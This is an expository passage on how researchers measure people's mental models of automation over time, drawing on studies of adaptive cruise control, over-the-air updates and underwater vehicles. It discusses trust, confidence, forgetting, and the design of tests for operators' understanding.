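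The score for features covered in the tutorial has a different problem, because it comes from two questions that are almost identical in the printed questionnaire. Question 1 is "What happens after someone presses the 'I handle it' button?", and question 4 leaves out "someone". Their options differ only in details, such as whether the alarm stops in "all phones" or "all other phones". If staff received the questionnaire as printed, the rise from 0.13 to 0.42 shows that more of them had learned what one button does. If the printed version is a mistake, readers do not know what the other question was. This problem does not affect the results for features *not* covered in the tutorial.

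The robot itself may have changed, because the researchers visited during the first weeks to fix a problem with its navigation. None of the six questions was directly about navigation, but one was about what staff should do when something obstructs the robot. People who saw it struggle before the repair could have formed a different understanding than people who arrived later.

### What drivers learn from uneventful drives

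Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, but its sensors can miss some vehicles and objects, so drivers should know its limits. In a simulator experiment that Beggiato and Krems published in 2013, 51 drivers each read one of three descriptions of the same ACC system. One description was correct, one left out the problems that would occur, and one added problems that never occurred. Each group of 17 then drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway three times within six weeks.

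According to Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, the mental models of the two misinformed groups became more like those of the correctly informed group. Drivers who had read nothing about the real problems discovered them on the road, while those who had read about non-existent problems gradually stopped believing in them.

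Trust followed a different pattern. It grew steadily in the correctly informed group and in the group that had expected too many problems, though the latter started with less trust. In the group whose description had left problems out, trust fell over the three drives and did not recover, even though these drivers' beliefs about the system were becoming more accurate. A researcher who used trust to measure understanding would have missed this group's learning.

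Beggiato also tracked drivers' expectations indirectly, through a visual search task that participants did on a screen while driving. They did less of it when they expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers did the task more slowly in risky situations from the start, whereas drivers who knew of no problems did so only after they had experienced one. Participants don't have to read any statements, so the measure can't give them new ideas, which makes it attractive for studies with many measurements. However, it can't show what a wary driver thinks might happen.

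*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) reports a follow-up on real roads, in which 15 drivers used an ACC car ten times on the same route over two months. They all read the owner's manual first. Learning, trust and acceptance followed the power law of learning, by which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement. If a driver makes 9 mistakes on the first drive and 6 on the second, the law predicts 4 on the fourth and between 2 and 3 on the eighth. Most of the learning therefore happens early, and in this study it levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 kilometres.

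A researcher who first tests people after a month will miss most of the change in their understanding, so the tests should be close together at first and further apart later.

The drivers also tended to lose correct beliefs about limits that they had read about in the manual but never met on the road. The simulator drivers had dropped their false beliefs in the same way, when the problems they expected did not occur. Drivers can't tell from an uneventful drive whether a problem is imaginary or merely rare. If a limit shows up on average once every 1,000 kilometres, a driver has a 69% chance of never meeting it in the 370 kilometres of the ten drives. The chance may be 100% on a single route, because some limits show up only at a kind of bend or junction that the route does not have.

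It is less clear whether these drivers had forgotten the manual or had concluded that the limits did not matter. The recommended periodic reminder suits both cases, but the two groups should answer differently. Someone who has forgotten should choose "don't know", while someone who has concluded that the limits do not matter will disagree with the statement and feel sure about it. A group that read the manual and then did not drive for two months would have shown how much was due to forgetting alone.

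### Six months with a new car

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed people who had just bought their first car with ACC. Thirty-seven owners completed the same assessment six times over about six months. The assessment had 20 true-or-false questions with confidence ratings, and three traffic scenes in which owners described what the car would do.

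| Week | All questions right | Questions about limits right | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68.6% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 69.9% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 73.2% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 70.6% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 74.9% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

After a month, owners' confidence kept rising, but their test scores no longer clearly rose. Only the rise in confidence was significant (p < .001, against p = .08 for the test scores). These trends can be compared, but the percentages cannot be compared directly, because an owner who chose "no confidence" every time would still get 25% for confidence.

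These owners seem to have learned about the limits of ACC, whereas the drivers in Beggiato and colleagues' on-road study forgot some of them. However, the on-road drivers had just read the manual when they started, so they knew a lot that they could forget. The new owners had more to learn, since they got only 57.5% of the questions about limits right.

Individual scores changed far more than the average score did. Judging by the reported test statistic, the changes from the first week to the last had a standard deviation of about 22 points, or five questions. Some of that variation must be chance, but how much is unknown because no group took the test twice without driving in between.

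Carney and colleagues sorted the owners into four groups by their scores and confidence in the last week. The most worrying group had 12 people, whose average score was 67.0% and whose confidence was 89.8%. Over the six months, their scores fell by 3.6 points and their confidence rose by 18.5. The fall in scores is weak evidence, because an unlucky last test made an owner more likely to be placed in a low-scoring group. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, and it resembles the hospital staff's growing certainty about features they could not have learned about.

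After six months of ownership, 27 of the owners also drove in a simulator and met situations that ACC could not handle, such as a slow motorcycle ahead. Their test scores did not predict how quickly they reacted. Compared with people from an earlier study, the owners knew more than a group with weak mental models but less than a group that had received extensive training. The trained group also reacted faster to the motorcycle than the owners did.

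The kind of experience seems to matter as much as the amount. In a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that also funded Carney and colleagues, people drove in four sessions. Those who met only routine events needed all four to reach the level of understanding that others had after one session with rare events. Researchers should therefore record what people encountered between two measurements as well as how many hours they drove. Carney and colleagues did ask owners every week whether the car had behaved in a way they did not understand.

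### When the software changes

Manufacturers now change how cars steer and brake through remote software updates, and companies also keep adding behaviours to underwater vehicles. An update like this can make an operator's correct mental model wrong, and their rating of their own understanding may stay at 6 because they haven't noticed the change.

In the dissertation *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Kim (2024) studied drivers' understanding of new assistance systems and their confidence in that understanding. With a collision warning system, people who had tried the new version were more confident than people who had not, but understood it no better. With a system that helps to control the car, people who had tried it understood it better but were not necessarily more confident. The results may differ because a collision warning system rarely acts, so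 a drive teaches people little about when it will fail to warn them, whereas a driver can watch a control system work all the time. Averaging the results over both systems would have hidden this difference.

Kim also found that features common to the old and new systems were associated with better understanding of the new one, and inconsistencies between them with more difficulty. This suggests testing people after an update by asking about features that it changed, left alone and added, and counting answers that used to be right separately from other wrong answers. Suppose that an underwater vehicle used to surface whenever it lost contact with the shore, but now stays under water and continues its survey. An operator who says that it will surface remembers the old rule and needs to be told that the update changed it. An operator who says that it will return to the harbour has forgotten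 the old rule or never knew it, and does not need to hear about the update in particular.

If scores also fall for features the update didn't change, the operators may be forgetting, or news of the update may have made them doubt what they knew. When a company updates half its fleet first, researchers can use the operators of the other half as a comparison group, since both groups forget at about the same rate and only one has new software.

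Chiyah Garcia and colleagues raised the harder case of robots that continuously adapt their behaviour in 2020. Changes in these robots can't be dated by a software update, and two vehicles of the same make may behave differently. The researcher could save a copy of each vehicle's control software on the day of the test, run the questionnaire's situations in simulation, and mark each operator's answers against how their own vehicle behaved. This is laborious, and the answers might be out of date within a week. It may be more useful to ask operators what makes the vehicle adapt and how far it can depart from its usual behaviour, because those rules change less often.

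### What a constrained task makes possible

In the same paper, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues wrote that their earlier work had shown that it was possible to track mental models "through a constrained task", a term they did not define. In the 2018 experiment, the constraint was that everyone watched the same three short recordings in one sitting and heard explanations of particular events. That experiment could not measure a change, but the idea is worth considering on its own.

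Suppose operators watch a recording of one ascent and rate the same statements before and after an explanation, all within ten minutes. The short session almost rules out forgetting and software changes as causes of different ratings, and it limits the operators' new experience to what they saw in the recording. A control group given an empty explanation can account for measurement error. Because the researcher knows why the vehicle ascended, the statements can have right answers. Everyone also has the same event in mind, so a 5 from one operator and a 3 from another at least concern the same thing. It is therefore reasonable to claim that a constrained task makes it much easier to tell whether an explanation changed what people believed.

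"Tracking" implies more than that, because two measurements ten minutes apart cannot show what happens over the following month. Doyle and Ford describe a view among psychologists that people store some knowledge permanently but build other mental structures temporarily, for the task at hand. An operator who has just read "GPS fix" could answer every question about the ascent from such a temporary structure and lose it by the next shift. The hospital staff had weeks to consolidate what they learned, and neither their results nor the drivers' forgetting of the limits of ACC could have appeared within ten minutes.

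With only one event, the researcher also can't measure whether an operator's understanding transfers to different missions. An operator who has learned to recognise a GPS fix would give the same answer as one who has learned to say "GPS fix" whenever the dot on the map begins to circle.

Four weeks after the explanation, a researcher could show the same operators two more recordings, one of an ascent for a GPS fix and one of an ascent because of a low battery, with the battery reading visible on the display. An operator who attributes both ascents to a GPS fix remembers the explanation but applies it too broadly, and might ignore a failing vehicle.
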